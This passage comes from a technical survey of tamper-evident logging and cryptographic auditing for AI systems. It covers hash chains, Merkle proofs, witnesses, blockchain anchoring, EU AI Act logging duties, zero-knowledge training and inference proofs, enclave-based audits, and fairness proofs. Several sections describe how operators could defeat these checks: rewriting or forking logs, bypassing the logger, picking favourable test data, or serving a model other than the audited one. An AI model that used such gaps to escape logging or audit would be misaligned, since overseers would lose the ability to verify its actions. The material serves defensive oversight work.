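A chain is inconvenient for checking a single entry. To show a customer that entry 3 is in the log, the bank would also have to hand over every later entry, and those may concern other customers. Several designs therefore also build a Merkle tree over the entries, with leaf hashes *m*₁ to *m*₄, pair hashes *m*₁₂ and *m*₃₄, and root *R*₄. The Merkle path for entry 3, called its inclusion proof, is *m*₄ and *m*₁₂. The bank signs the root together with the number of entries and the time to produce a signed head.

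The number of entries matters because some designs fill an incomplete tree by repeating its last leaf. A log of three entries then has the same root as a log of four entries whose last entry repeats the third. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) removes this ambiguity by signing the count and checking every proof against it.

As the log grows, the bank also has to show that it has only added entries. Certificate Transparency does this with a consistency proof. Suppose the customer's lawyer saved the signed head for the first three entries, whose root is *R*₃ = H(1 ‖ *m*₁₂ ‖ *m*₃). The bank sends *m*₁₂, *m*₃ and *m*₄. The lawyer recomputes *R*₃ from the first two values and *R*₄ from all three, and compares them with the two signed heads. If the bank had changed entry 3 in the meantime, it would need a hash collision to pass both checks. For a log of a million entries,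 a consistency proof contains at most 21 hashes.

### Keeping a copy of the head elsewhere

The bank could replace the stored hashes of entries 3 and 4 in the altered log with the recomputed ones, and the log would then pass every check. A signature would not prevent this, because the bank holds the signing key. An operator who controls the only copy can rewrite any entry and recompute the hashes from there on. It can also delete entries from the end, since the first three entries are themselves a valid log. An outsider can detect such changes only if someone other than the bank kept the original head, a916, to compare with the log.

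Published detection rates apply only to the attacks that were tested. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) edited, deleted, reordered or inserted entries in 2,000 logs. The verifier detected every change, but the tests did not include an attacker who recomputes the whole chain. Nakrani acknowledges that anyone who controls the storage could do this, and leaves storing copies of the chain's head elsewhere to future work.

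Bindschaedler and colleagues tried each kind of tampering at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The hash chain detected nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing only those at the last entry, which no later entry depends on. Adding a Merkle tree raised both rates to 100%, because the verifier could compare the log with leaf hashes saved when each batch was complete. An attacker who could also replace the saved hashes would still avoid detection.

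They also tested forks, in which an operator keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different people. Each version is valid on its own, so neither the chain nor the tree detected any forks. The verifier detected every fork when it compared the logs with heads published on a blockchain. Kao uses "non-equivocation" to mean that one head fits only one log, but this property does not stop an operator from signing two heads.

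The bank can send its heads to a timestamping authority, which signs each one with the current time. It can register them in a transparency log, a public append-only log that another organisation runs. It can also use witnesses, independent parties who remember the latest head, check a consistency proof for each new one, and countersign it. If customers accept only heads that the same honest witness has signed, the bank cannot show them different versions of the ledger.

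An outside copy protects only the entries that the last published head covers. An attacker who takes over the bank's server can rewrite any later entries and make the server log false ones from then on. At one event per second, publishing a head after every 100 events leaves at most 100 seconds of history open to rewriting. The operator can lengthen this period by publishing late, so someone has to check that heads arrive on schedule.

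### When a blockchain helps

A log's operator can also publish its heads on a public blockchain. Wang (2026), in *Who Audits the Auditor?*, considers a blockchain necessary to guard against a powerful insider, because an append-only log depends on a trusted operator. This is a good argument against a log that a company runs for itself without witnesses, but it is much weaker if outsiders hold the heads.

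Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend blockchains more narrowly, for parties that never agreed on a neutral third party. For example, one company's AI agent might delegate a task to another company's agent, and the companies might later disagree about who authorised it. If the heads of the hash chains are on a public blockchain, neither company has to trust the other's server or choice of authority. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage enough for internal audits. If two companies have already agreed on an auditor, a transparency log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler.

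A verifier still needs prior agreement on which blockchain account belongs to which company. For each batch, the chain holds only a 32-byte hash and a link to the previous hash, so it can't be used to recover entries that the operator has lost or refuses to disclose. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test their system against a timestamping authority or a transparency log, so its advantage over these rests on their analysis of whom each method requires people to trust.

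Wang points out that a private chain adds nothing, because a company that controls all the computers maintaining the chain can rewrite it like any database. For most companies, Wang recommends a consortium chain, which the company runs with its auditors and regulators. It stays secure as long as fewer than a third of the participants are dishonest. For keeping records, it is much like a log with witnesses.

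The cost depends mainly on the network and on how much data goes onto it. Bindschaedler and colleagues found that publishing each head used about 91,800 units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computation. They calculated prices for Ethereum itself and for a layer-2 network, which processes transactions separately and settles them on Ethereum in batches. The table gives their figures for 100,000 events.

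| Events per published head | Exposed history at one event per second | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a layer-2 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

Wang's system for detecting fraudulent payments records much more on the chain: the details of each payment request, the model's fraud score, the five features that most influenced the score, and every approval. Recording each payment uses 751,000 units of gas, which Wang says costs $56.33 on Ethereum, about 50 cents on the layer-2 networks Arbitrum and Optimism, and usually less than one cent on Polygon. Confirmation on Polygon takes 3 to 5 seconds, and the system handles about 200 transactions a minute. Wang gives the daily limit as 8,640 transactions, but 200 a minute would be 288,000 a day.

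Putting payment details on a public chain also makes them permanently visible. Agent Flight Recorder instead encrypts each event with a separate key and stores it off the chain. An auditor who investigates three events receives only the keys to those three, and a zero-knowledge proof about the committed events could avoid disclosing even those.

### What recent systems record

AuditWeave is for reviewers who have to justify a specific conclusion. It records source documents, retrievals, data transformations, model outputs, decisions and human sign-offs, and links each event to the earlier events it relied on. For example, a reviewer can start from a bank's recommendation and follow the links back to the documents behind it. Recording takes 22 microseconds per event, compared with 0.24 microseconds for an unprotected list, and verifying 100,000 events takes 1.2 seconds.

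Agent Flight Recorder covers AI agents that use tools. For each action, it records what the model proposed, which safety rules the software applied, whether a human approved, which command ran and what changed as a result. It also records the data the agent had read, the code versions and who delegated the task. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because model providers may forbid customers from logging it. Recording takes about 48 microseconds per event, compared with 20 for plain text logging.

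The fixed structure also makes the log easier to search. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain text log for the safety check on a destructive command, they got 79 matches, only one of them relevant. Searching the corresponding field in the structured log returned only the right event. They wrote both the simulated incident and the queries, so investigators of real incidents may see a smaller benefit.

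Kao's design turns every event into the same number of hashes, typically 8 to 12, plus a signature. Because every record is the same size, its length can't reveal what happened, whereas a long entry in an ordinary medical log may reveal that a patient had a scan. As with any bare hash, fields with only a few possible values still need a random string to hide them.

Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, log the publication of models instead of their use. They extend Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software, as follows:

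1. The publisher creates a temporary signing key and logs in with an existing account, for example at Google.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the key to that account, typically for ten minutes.
3. The publisher hashes the model files and signs the result.
4. Rekor, Sigstore's public log, records the signature and returns an inclusion proof, which the publisher distributes with the model.

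People who download the model can check that they have the same version as everyone else. Publishers can watch the log for signatures they did not make, which would reveal that someone had used their account. Publishers signed fewer than 2% of the models on Hugging Face with an earlier option that required them to manage their own keys. The whole process takes 1.4 seconds for a 14-gigabyte model and 32 minutes for the 2.3 terabytes of files published with Llama-3.1-405B, and hashing takes most of the time for large models. As Meiklejohn and colleagues note, a signature does not show what a model does or how the publisher trained it. It also cannot help customers who use a model over the internet and never receive the file.

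Ojewale and colleagues propose the broadest record. It covers the sources and licences of the training data, then training, evaluation, release and monitoring. Approvals and waivers get separate entries that give their reasons and the limits on their scope. The bank could use such a log to find out who allowed the chatbot to go live and under what conditions. No single organisation controls all these stages, so the design uses shared identifiers to connect the logs of model developers, vendors and users. *AuditableLLM* covers one part of this life cycle by recording each update to a model in a hash chain.

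| Design | What one entry covers | Time per entry |
|---|---|---|
| AuditWeave, Nakrani | A step in reaching a conclusion | 22 µs |
| Agent Flight Recorder, Bindschaedler and colleagues | An agent's action | 48 µs |
| Constant-size evidence, Kao | Any event, as a fixed number of hashes | 28 µs |
| RuntimeGuard-AI V2, Beshane | A decision to allow or block a request | 142 µs, or 16 ms with confirmed storage |
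| Fraud detection, Wang | A payment request with its fraud score | 23 ms, plus 3–5 s for confirmation |
| Sigstore for models, Meiklejohn and colleagues | The publication of a model | 1.4 s to 32 min |
| Lifecycle audit trail, Ojewale and colleagues | A technical event or a human decision | "Modest overhead" |

An unaltered entry can still be false. In Wang's system, an attacker who controls the fraud model's server can submit a false score, and the blockchain will preserve it.

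### When a record counts as stored

When a program writes to a file, the operating system usually keeps the data in memory for a while before writing them to disk. If the machine loses power before then, a chatbot may have sent an answer but lost the record of it.

Beshane's RuntimeGuard-AI V2 makes this risk explicit. It checks each request to an AI system against a policy and returns the decision with a signed receipt. The receipt contains a hash of the record, the record's number in the log, and a marker showing whether storage was complete. In buffered mode, the software returns the receipt before the record is safely on disk and marks the record as not durable. In the two synchronized modes, it first waits for the operating system to confirm that the record is on disk.

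On a laptop chip with four threads, buffered mode handled 27,193 requests per second, with a median delay of 0.14 milliseconds. The synchronized modes handled about 242 per second, with a median delay of 16 milliseconds. Using eight threads left their throughput the same and raised the delay to 32 milliseconds, because the software writes records one at a time to keep them in order. A delay of 16 milliseconds hardly matters for a chatbot that takes seconds to answer, but a large service would have to save many records at once or split its log.

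Records can also disappear without a crash. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) measured how many records were lost when several processes wrote to the same log file at once. The loss was 9.66% with two processes, 21.93% with four, and 31.32% with eight. The software gave no warning, and it silently skipped damaged lines when it read the file. Jing then made each process lock the file and wait until its record was on disk. This eliminated the loss in all tests with up to eight processes, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

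The same log had been complete when actions ran one after another, so routine testing would not have revealed the problem. A hash chain might not reveal it either. If a record disappears before the next writer reads the head, the next entry links to the one before the missing record, and the chain still verifies.

### Events that nobody logged

The main weakness of all these ledgers is that they can miss events. A hash chain shows whether somebody removed or changed an existing entry, but it cannot reveal an event that was never logged. If an engineer at the bank connects the chatbot directly to a customer database and bypasses the logging software, the log remains valid but does not contain those queries. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their system, and Beshane likewise excludes requests that bypass the policy check.

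One way to prevent unrecorded actions is to make each action depend on its ledger entry. In Wang's system, a program on the blockchain holds the money and releases it only after recording the fraud score and all the approvals. An insider cannot make a payment through this program without leaving a record, but could still use an ordinary bank transfer. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway between an agent and its tools in an attested enclave. Outsiders could then check that the gateway runs the published recording code, but the agent must have no other route to its tools.

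An affected customer who has a signed receipt from RuntimeGuard-AI can demand the matching ledger entry and an inclusion proof for it. If the operator cannot produce them, the receipt is evidence that the entry is missing.

Another approach is to compare the log with a count that comes from somewhere else. Doğru (2026), in *Transformation Evidence and Coverage Reconciliation for Auditable Data Disclosure*, proposes this for automated clients that reach a database through a gateway. The gateway issues a receipt for each access, and the database keeps its own activity counters. The check covers a fixed period:

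1. The reconciler, ideally someone independent of the gateway, saves the database's counters at the start and at the end.
2. For each type of query whose counter has risen, the reconciler works out which tables it touched.
3. The reconciler then looks for receipts from that period that name those tables.

Each item gets one of five results: matched, observed without a receipt, receipted without an observation, excluded under a rule the operator declared beforehand, or indeterminate. If any counter has gone down, the whole check fails, because somebody may have reset the counter to hide activity.

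The comparison checks only whether a receipt names the table. It does not count accesses, because one request to the gateway can cause several database queries. If there were a single receipt for a table of customer incomes, a thousand unlogged queries to that table in the same period would pass the check. The method is good at finding tables that someone reached only by bypassing the gateway, but poor at finding extra queries to tables in regular use.

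Clock problems could also make a properly logged access look like a bypass. In one test, a receipt's timestamp was three seconds before the period began, and the draft classes such cases as indeterminate. A company that runs both the gateway and the database can also suppress the counters, or drop the latest receipts, since the remaining ones still form a valid chain. Doğru recommends registering the results in a transparency log run by someone else, which at least prevents the company from quietly withdrawing them. The document is an individual draft submitted to the IETF, not a standard, and its one implementation has run at a single site since July 2026.

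### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and let providers and users monitor how the system operates. Other articles require providers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, the logs must also record certain details, including the time of each use and the people who verified the result. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, so the bank's lending model would fall under these rules, while a chatbot that only explains mortgages might not.

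As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the EU postponed them through an amending regulation published on 24 July. The law firm Garrigues gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI systems built into regulated products.

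Article 12 does not require a blockchain or any other cryptographic tamper evidence, as Bindschaedler and colleagues note. An ordinary log file that the company can edit may therefore be enough. Beshane points out that logging also does not by itself satisfy the Act's separate requirement of human oversight. A company that wants to prove later that its log is genuine has to add a hash chain and outside copies of the head on its own initiative. The hash chain takes only tens of microseconds per event, and putting the copies on a layer-2 network costs only a few dollars per 100,000 events.

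## Audits that combine a ledger with proofs

A ledger can preserve a false entry, and a proof is of little use in a later dispute if nobody knows which model and data it refers to. Several systems therefore combine the two as follows:

1. The provider publishes commitments to its training data and to the finished weights.
2. It proves that training on the committed data produced the committed weights.
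3. An outsider asks a question in the form of a program *F*. The provider publishes the answer *F*(data, weights) with a proof that refers to the same commitments.

*F* might count the training records that came from a particular website, or measure the model's accuracy on a test. Every answer refers to the same commitments, so the provider cannot train on one dataset and then answer a copyright question about another. Everyone sees the same commitments on the ledger, which also records when the provider published them.

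### ZKAudit

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built ZKAudit, which covers all three steps. It is for providers who want to keep their data and weights secret and cannot find an auditor both sides trust. The main cryptographic alternative is secure multiparty computation, in which several parties would train the model jointly. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that this could require up to 5 petabytes of network traffic for an eight-layer image classifier.

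The training part, ZKAudit-T, works as follows:

1. The trainer commits to each training example separately, sorts the commitments and publishes the list.
2. A public source of random bits determines the order in which the trainer uses the examples.
3. Starting from random weights or a public model, the trainer runs gradient descent in that order. It makes zero-knowledge succinct arguments that cover the forward pass, the backward pass and the update for each batch.
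4. The trainer publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

In the audit part, ZKAudit-I, a user sends a program *F*. The trainer runs it on the committed data and weights and publishes the output with a proof. The proved computation also hashes the weights, and the hash must match the commitment from step 4. The trainer can refuse to run *F*, and sometimes will, because a valid *F* could print the whole training set.

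The random bits that set the order of the examples have to appear after the trainer has published its list, because the order affects the finished model. If there is no public source of random bits, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues let the trainer use the Merkle root of the committed data, and hash it repeatedly to get more. This assumes that the hash function behaves like a random oracle. It also gives the trainer some control over the order. The trainer can redo one commitment with a new random string, which changes the root, and repeat this privately until it finds an order it likes. With a public source, the trainer would have to publish a new list for each attempt, and a ledger would preserve the discarded lists.

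Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested ZKAudit on MobileNet v2, an image classifier, and on a small system that recommends films. Proving one training step on one image took 47.5 seconds when numbers had 12 binary digits after the point and 328 seconds when they had 15. Each proof was 9 kilobytes long and took about 10 milliseconds to check. With 15 digits, the classifiers were almost as accurate as ordinary ones, scoring 79.7% against 80.4% on flowers, for example, and 38.5% against 39.0% on skin diseases. Rounding to the nearest unit was essential, because three versions of MobileNet lost 9.6 to 11.3 percentage points of accuracy on a standard image test when they always rounded down.

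The whole audit fails if an attacker breaks any one of its hashes or proofs, so the chances of failure add up, and the security level in bits falls by the logarithm of the number of hashes and proofs. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues give a formula that instead divides the bits of security by that number, which would leave almost none after a few hundred steps. However, they use the logarithm in their worked example, where millions of steps reduce the security level by about 25 bits, from 128 to roughly 103.

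### What ZKAudit's audits cost

The prices below come from measured proving times and the rates of a cloud provider.

| Audit | Question | System | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censorship | Does the model rank an item suspiciously low? | Film recommender | $0.42 or $10.59 |
| Copyright | Does any training image resemble the rights holder's? | Flower classifier, 1,020 training images | $108 |
| Demographic | How does the training data represent different groups? | Same classifier | $108 |
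| Counterfactual | How would recommendations change with other inputs or settings? | Film recommender | $8,456 |

In the censorship audit, the provider proves the model's scores for the suspect item and for randomly chosen items. The share of items that score lower gives an estimate of the item's rank. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, says that an estimate is off by more than ε with probability at most δ if the sample contains at least

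*n* = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

items. With δ = 10%, an error of 5 percentage points requires 600 items and an error of 1 point requires 14,979, which are the two sample sizes behind the prices. The actual errors were 1.1 and 0.1 points. The film dataset contains only 3,706 films, so scoring every film once for a given user would have produced the exact rank for about $2.60. Sampling saves money only with a much larger catalogue. The audit also covers only the model's ranking, so it would miss separate software that hides an item afterwards.

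For the copyright audit, the provider reduces each training image to a list of features and proves that none of these lists is close to the list for the rights holder's image. The result is only as reliable as the program that extracts the features. At about ten cents per image, auditing a billion images would cost around $100 million.

These prices exclude the proof of training, except for the counterfactual audit, which requires two proven training runs. For image classifiers, proving a run that came within one percentage point of ordinary accuracy cost at least $282. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare the $8,456 with the $13 million that a large US company pays on average for a financial audit. But they trained their recommender on only 900,000 ratings, and a commercial one would cost far more to audit. They expected folding to reduce proving costs at least tenfold but had not implemented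 it.

ZKAudit's developers acknowledge two main limitations. ZKAudit does not protect against data poisoning, in which somebody alters or adds training examples to make the model misbehave. The training proof still passes, because the trainer did train on the committed data. ZKAudit also reveals the model's architecture, which determines the program that the proofs are about. In *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) suggest that a regulator could check the proofs privately and issue a certificate. This would keep the architecture secret from the public, but customers would have to trust the regulator.

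### From raw data to the deployed model

A commitment does not show where the data came from. Balan and colleagues divide the life of a model into six stages: collecting raw data, turning it into a training set, training, evaluation, inference, and unlearning (removing the influence of particular records). In 2025 they found methods for proving parts of this pipeline, but no system that covered all of it.

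A training proof starts from arrays of numbers, so a provider that trains on pictures also has to prove that it decompressed, filtered and rescaled them correctly. A camera can sign the original photograph, but the signature no longer matches after somebody crops the picture. An early system, PhotoProof, took 306 seconds to prove that an edited 128 × 128 image came from a signed original, and a later one proves redactions of ultra-high-definition images in under a second. To connect the raw data to the training set, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues suggest combining ZKAudit with databases that prove their query results and with general-purpose proofs of the preprocessing.

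Another gap arises because training proofs and inference proofs often round the weights differently, so the same model can have two commitments that do not match. The provider then also has to prove that both commitments belong to the same model. ZKAudit avoids this by using compatible proofs for both stages. Balan and colleagues recommend a separate proof for each stage that also checks the commitments from the previous stage, which is how proof-carrying data would handle the pipeline.

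In the first system to prove unlearning, people whose data the provider has removed must check every later version of the model, because the provider could add the data back.

### Audits without a proof of training

Many audit questions concern only the finished model. South and colleagues therefore leave out the training proof. The provider publishes a hash of the weights and proves the model's answer to each question in a test. It can then publish the results in three ways:

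- A bundle of all the proofs is easy to produce, but it reveals every answer, which a competitor could use to train an imitation. It also lets auditors look for problems that the test was not designed to find, such as lower accuracy for one group of people.
- A single combined proof is more convenient to check on a blockchain, but it takes more computation and still reveals the answers.
- A custom proof reveals only the final score, but somebody has to review the program that calculates it.

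Proving one answer took 0.3 seconds for a small digit classifier and 142 seconds for an image generator with about a million weights.

Scaramuzza and colleagues developed ZKMLOps, software that runs such audits as a repeatable procedure. Each proof refers to a hash of the compiled model and to the Merkle root of a list of approved inputs, so a company cannot substitute either unnoticed. For models with 110 to 7,800 weights, managing the procedure took about half a second, or 29–38% of the total time. Making a proof took roughly 100,000 times as long as running one of these models. For larger image classifiers, proving times stayed between 7.7 and 7.9 seconds, even though the largest needed 30 times as many multiplications as the smallest. They attribute this to the proof system, which pads every computation to a power of two. Such padding would normally hide a difference of only about a factor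 of two, so these timings need an independent check.

Trusted hardware can keep both the test and the weights secret with less computation. In Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues' *Attestable Audits* (2025), the auditor and the provider each encrypt their files for an enclave that both have verified by attestation. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall result, with a signed statement that links the result to the hashes of the model, the test data and the test program. A public transparency log stores this statement. When a customer later sends a prompt, another enclave checks that it has loaded the audited model and signs the reply together with the audit result.

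The prototype tested a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model with 8 billion weights, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It ran on ordinary processors and produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but this figure is for a processor without an enclave. At the prices they give, the enclave version cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU version's $0.12. They expect enclaves on GPUs to reduce the overhead to about a factor of five.

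A provider can attest that it derived the compressed model from the uncompressed one, audit the compressed model and serve the uncompressed one. But the compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a broad multiple-choice test and the uncompressed one 58.9%, so the score of one is only a rough guide to the score of the other. Running the audit on several vendors' hardware would reduce reliance on any one chip maker, but a flaw in any one enclave could leak the weights and the test.

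### Receipts for a single decision

Some problems appear only after a model has made a decision about a particular person. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, which lets that person request an audit long afterwards. Suppose several banks train a credit model together without showing each other their customers' data. Each bank commits to its data, and all of them sign the commitment to the finished model. A customer who applies for a loan gets a receipt that links together the commitments to the training data, the model, the application and the decision.

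If the customer contests the decision, the banks and the model's owner enter their original data and weights into a secure multiparty computation. The computation checks every input against the receipt and then runs the audit, which could, for example, find the training records that most influenced the decision. If a bank enters different data or disrupts the computation, the protocol identifies that bank. The banks must therefore keep their data for as long as customers may ask for an audit.

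Arc's method of checking inputs against commitments is up to 10,000 times faster and up to a million times more concise than the alternatives that Lycklama and colleagues tested. These figures are for that check alone, not for a complete audit. Arc also depends on parties not colluding, although Scaramuzza and colleagues list it among the methods that don't. At least one of the parties running the joint computation has to be honest, and some faster versions need an honest majority.

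### Checking an output against a published rule

In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) propose proof-carrying output, which involves checking the output instead of the computation that produced it. A named authority publishes a specification φ, a program that accepts or rejects an output *y* for signed inputs *x*. The AI system returns *y* with a formal proof that φ(*x*, *y*) = 1. The proof is a logical derivation that software such as the proof assistant Rocq can check, not a succinct argument.

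Suppose the rule is that people pay 20% tax on income above $10,000, and an AI system calculates a tax of $8,000 on an income of $50,000. The procedure is then:

1. An independent program checks the proof that $8,000 follows from the rule and the signed income statement.
2. The taxpayer commits to the query, the specification, the output, the proof, the version of the checking program and the time, and records the commitment in an append-only ledger.
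3. Only then does the taxpayer file the return. The proof stays secret unless there is an audit.

The taxpayer cannot later substitute a different justification or claim to have checked the result earlier. Nobody has to prove anything about the model's weights, because a correct output is acceptable whichever model produced it. Avni and colleagues implemented examples for tax, self-driving vehicles and recommendations.

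This method works only for rules that a program can decide, so it cannot judge free-form prose. Avni and colleagues also leave out of scope whether the inputs are authentic and whether the specification is correct. As with any ledger, a taxpayer who acts without recording anything leaves no entry to check.

### Testing a fairness claim

Suppose a bank wants to prove that its lending model treats two groups, A and B, equally. Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, use several definitions of fairness, of which the simplest is demographic parity. The model meets it within a threshold θ if

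|Pr[approved | A] − Pr[approved | B]| ≤ θ

The bank's model approves everyone who earns at least $40,000. The bank commits to the model and to a dataset of 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. In this dataset, 600 people in A and 590 in B earn that much. The bank proves that the approval rates are 60% and 59%. The difference is one percentage point, below a threshold of five, so the proof passes.

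But among the bank's real applicants, 60% of A and 35% of B earn at least $40,000, a difference of 25 percentage points. The proof is correct, but the bank chose a dataset that its model would pass. The proof would also still be valid if the bank used a different model for its customers, as in the "Volkswagen scenario". Scaramuzza and colleagues call this problem the "deployment integrity gap".

People also have to decide which definition of fairness is appropriate, because a proof shows only that the model meets the chosen one. The bank could argue that its model is fair because it treats any two people with the same income alike. Another common definition, equality of opportunity, compares approval rates only among applicants who would repay.

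### Fresh test data

An auditor can supply the test data so that the bank can't choose it, but the bank must not know the data in advance. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a provider who knows the audit data beforehand can obtain a valid certificate of over 99% accuracy for a model that scores under 30% on fresh data from the same source. Six of the nine published schemes it reviewed were at least partly vulnerable. The paper's remedy is to use test data independent of both the model and its training data. The auditor can ensure this by drawing the data only after the provider has committed to its model, as in *zkLLMPoT*, and a ledger can prove that the commitment came first.

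Fresh test data is expensive to collect. The auditor would need about 18,000 applicants from each group to measure the difference between the two approval rates to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Once the bank has seen these applicants, the auditor can't safely use them to test the bank's next model. An enclave that releases only the score lets the auditor reuse a secret test, although a provider that submits many slightly different models can still learn something from the scores. The auditor's applicants also have to resemble the bank's real ones, whose incomes may change after the audit.

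### Checks on live answers

The bank can show that it uses the audited model by proving that the model in the published commitment produced its decisions. It can answer customers at once and make the proofs later, or make them only for the answers that a customer challenges. South and colleagues call this strategy "predict, then prove".

Scaramuzza and colleagues tested a version in which the provider proves a random share of its answers and links the rest in a hash chain. For their 110-weight model, the average time per answer was 59 milliseconds when one answer in ten was proved and 5.7 milliseconds when one in a hundred was. Without proofs, it was about 5 microseconds. They also suggest attesting the running service, or keeping a signed log of every model file it loads.

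A bank with a biased model could still pass these checks by truthfully proving that it used the committed model for every decision. OATH addresses both problems by measuring fairness on the real applications. Each customer gives the auditor a commitment to their application, so the bank cannot change the application later. The auditor then checks the approval rates over all applications and has the bank prove a random sample of its decisions.

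The sample does not have to grow with the number of customers. If the two groups are the same size, the bank has to misreport at least 1.5% of all decisions to shift the difference in approval rates by three percentage points. A random sample of 300 decisions would then have about a 99% chance of including a false one. In Franzese and colleagues' tests, a customer waited 0.23 seconds for an answer, and the later audit took an average of 9.7 seconds per query for a network with 42.5 million weights.

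OATH works for models that produce a score and then a yes-or-no decision, so it does not cover a chatbot's advice. The bank could also distort the measured rates by discouraging people in group B from applying, or by submitting invented applications that improve its figures.

### Evidence for each kind of claim

Safety is harder to prove than fairness because no agreed formula defines it. Schnabl and colleagues' prototype certified that a model had produced toxic replies in 2.4% of the cases in one test. Whether that rate is low enough depends on how people will use the model. South and colleagues note that a proven evaluation could also include attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, but no set of tests covers every situation in which people might use a model.

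| Claim | Evidence it needs | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The right model gave this answer | A proof or attestation for the answer, checked against a public commitment | Other answers that nobody checked |
| The model came from the right data | A proof of training on committed data in a random order, and evidence of where the data came from | Poisoned, mislabelled or unlawful data |
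| The model achieved this score | A commitment to the weights before the auditor draws fresh questions, and a proof of the score | A test that measures the wrong thing |
| The model is fair | An agreed definition and threshold, approval rates for real applicants, and proofs of sampled decisions | Unfairness by another definition, or towards groups that the audit left out |
| The model is safe | Several independent tests on fresh cases, proof that the provider serves the tested model, monitoring after release, and expert judgement about acceptable risk | Dangerous behaviour in situations that nobody tested |

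## MathLedger: a design in which the ledger drives learning

*MathLedger* (Abdullah, 2026) proposes a closed loop in which recorded verification outcomes determine an AI system's next learning update, whereas the audits described so far check a system without changing what it learns. The system searches for mathematical proofs, a separate program checks them, a ledger records the results, and the system uses those results to adjust its search. Abdullah calls this Reflexive Formal Learning. The published experiments used a synthetic stand-in for the proof checker, and Abdullah does not claim that the system improved at any task.

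Developers often train models on human preferences, which are noisy and inconsistent, or use a proof checker only to discard bad outputs. MathLedger is meant to address this by using the checker's verdict as the training signal.

The learned component is a policy for choosing how to search for a proof. *MathLedger Field Manual* (Abdullah, 2026), a set of design notes, lists choices such as which earlier results to try first and how to divide the search effort. Reflexive Formal Learning does not adjust a neural network's weights directly, but a developer could still train a network in the usual way on the examples that the policy produces.

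### From input to policy update

One round of the loop, called an epoch, works as follows:

1. **Input.** The system receives a statement to prove, from a user or from a fixed curriculum.
2. **Proof or abstention.** The system searches for a proof and passes each candidate to a verifier. Abdullah intends to use the kernel of Lean, the small program in that proof assistant that checks every step. If the search runs out of time or memory, the system abstains.
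3. **Ledger entry.** Accepted proofs go into a block with Merkle root *R*ₜ. The head of the ledger becomes *L*ₜ = Hash(*L*ₜ₋₁ ‖ *R*ₜ), as in an ordinary hash chain.
4. **Double commitment.** The system computes a root *r*ₜ for the proofs and a root *u*ₜ for the user interface, including what the user confirmed. It then publishes *H*ₜ = Hash("EPOCH:" ‖ *r*ₜ ‖ *u*ₜ). Abdullah calls this dual attestation.
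5. **Policy update.** The system changes its policy according to the verifier's outcomes.

Like the prefixes in a Merkle tree, "EPOCH:" keeps different kinds of hash apart, in this case *H*ₜ and the ledger head *L*ₜ.

For each event *e*, such as an attempt at a proof, the outcome V(*e*) has one of three values:

- 1 if the verifier accepts the proof
- 0 if the verifier rejects it
- ⊥ if the system abstains

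The epistemic risk of a policy π is the probability that an event does not end in an accepted proof:

J(π) = Pr[V(*e*) ≠ 1]

If 100 attempts lead to 70 accepted proofs, 10 rejections and 20 abstentions, the estimated risk is 0.3. The policy then changes by the rule

πₜ₊₁ = πₜ ⊕ ηₜ·Φ(V(*e*ₜ), πₜ)

Here Φ turns the outcome into a proposed change, ηₜ is the learning rate, and ⊕ applies the change to the policy. Abdullah does not specify a formula for Φ. The update is meant to make choices that lead to accepted proofs more likely and choices that lead to failures or abstentions less likely.

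The system stores rejected attempts, abstentions, and any policy updates that a rule blocked in an evidence file, separate from the ledger of accepted proofs. Each run also records the hash of a registry of rules, such as limits on variance and conditions for allowing an update. An auditor could use the hash to check which rules were in force when the system blocked an update.

### One event of each outcome

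Suppose the policy keeps a score for each of two search methods, splitting into cases and rewriting, and picks each with probability proportional to its score. Both scores start at 1.0, and the learning rate is 0.1. Let Φ be +1 for a method that produced an accepted proof and −1 for a method that ended in rejection or abstention.

**Accepted.** A user asks whether "P and (Q or R)" implies "(P and Q) or (P and R)", an example from the field manual. The system splits the problem into a case where Q is true and a case where R is true, and proves both. The verifier accepts the proof, so V(*e*) = 1. The proof goes into the next block, the user's click on "accept" goes into *u*ₜ, and the score for splitting into cases rises to 1.1.

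The user asks for a proof that P implies "P and Q". The system tries rewriting and produces a candidate proof that uses Q without justifying it. The verifier rejects the candidate, so V(*e*) = 0. The system adds no statement to the ledger, records the refuted attempt in the evidence file, and lowers the score for rewriting to 0.9.

**Abstained.** The next statement has seven variables and twelve levels of nesting. The system splits it into cases and runs out of time, so V(*e*) = ⊥. The system records an abstention in the evidence file, and the score for splitting into cases drops back to 1.0.

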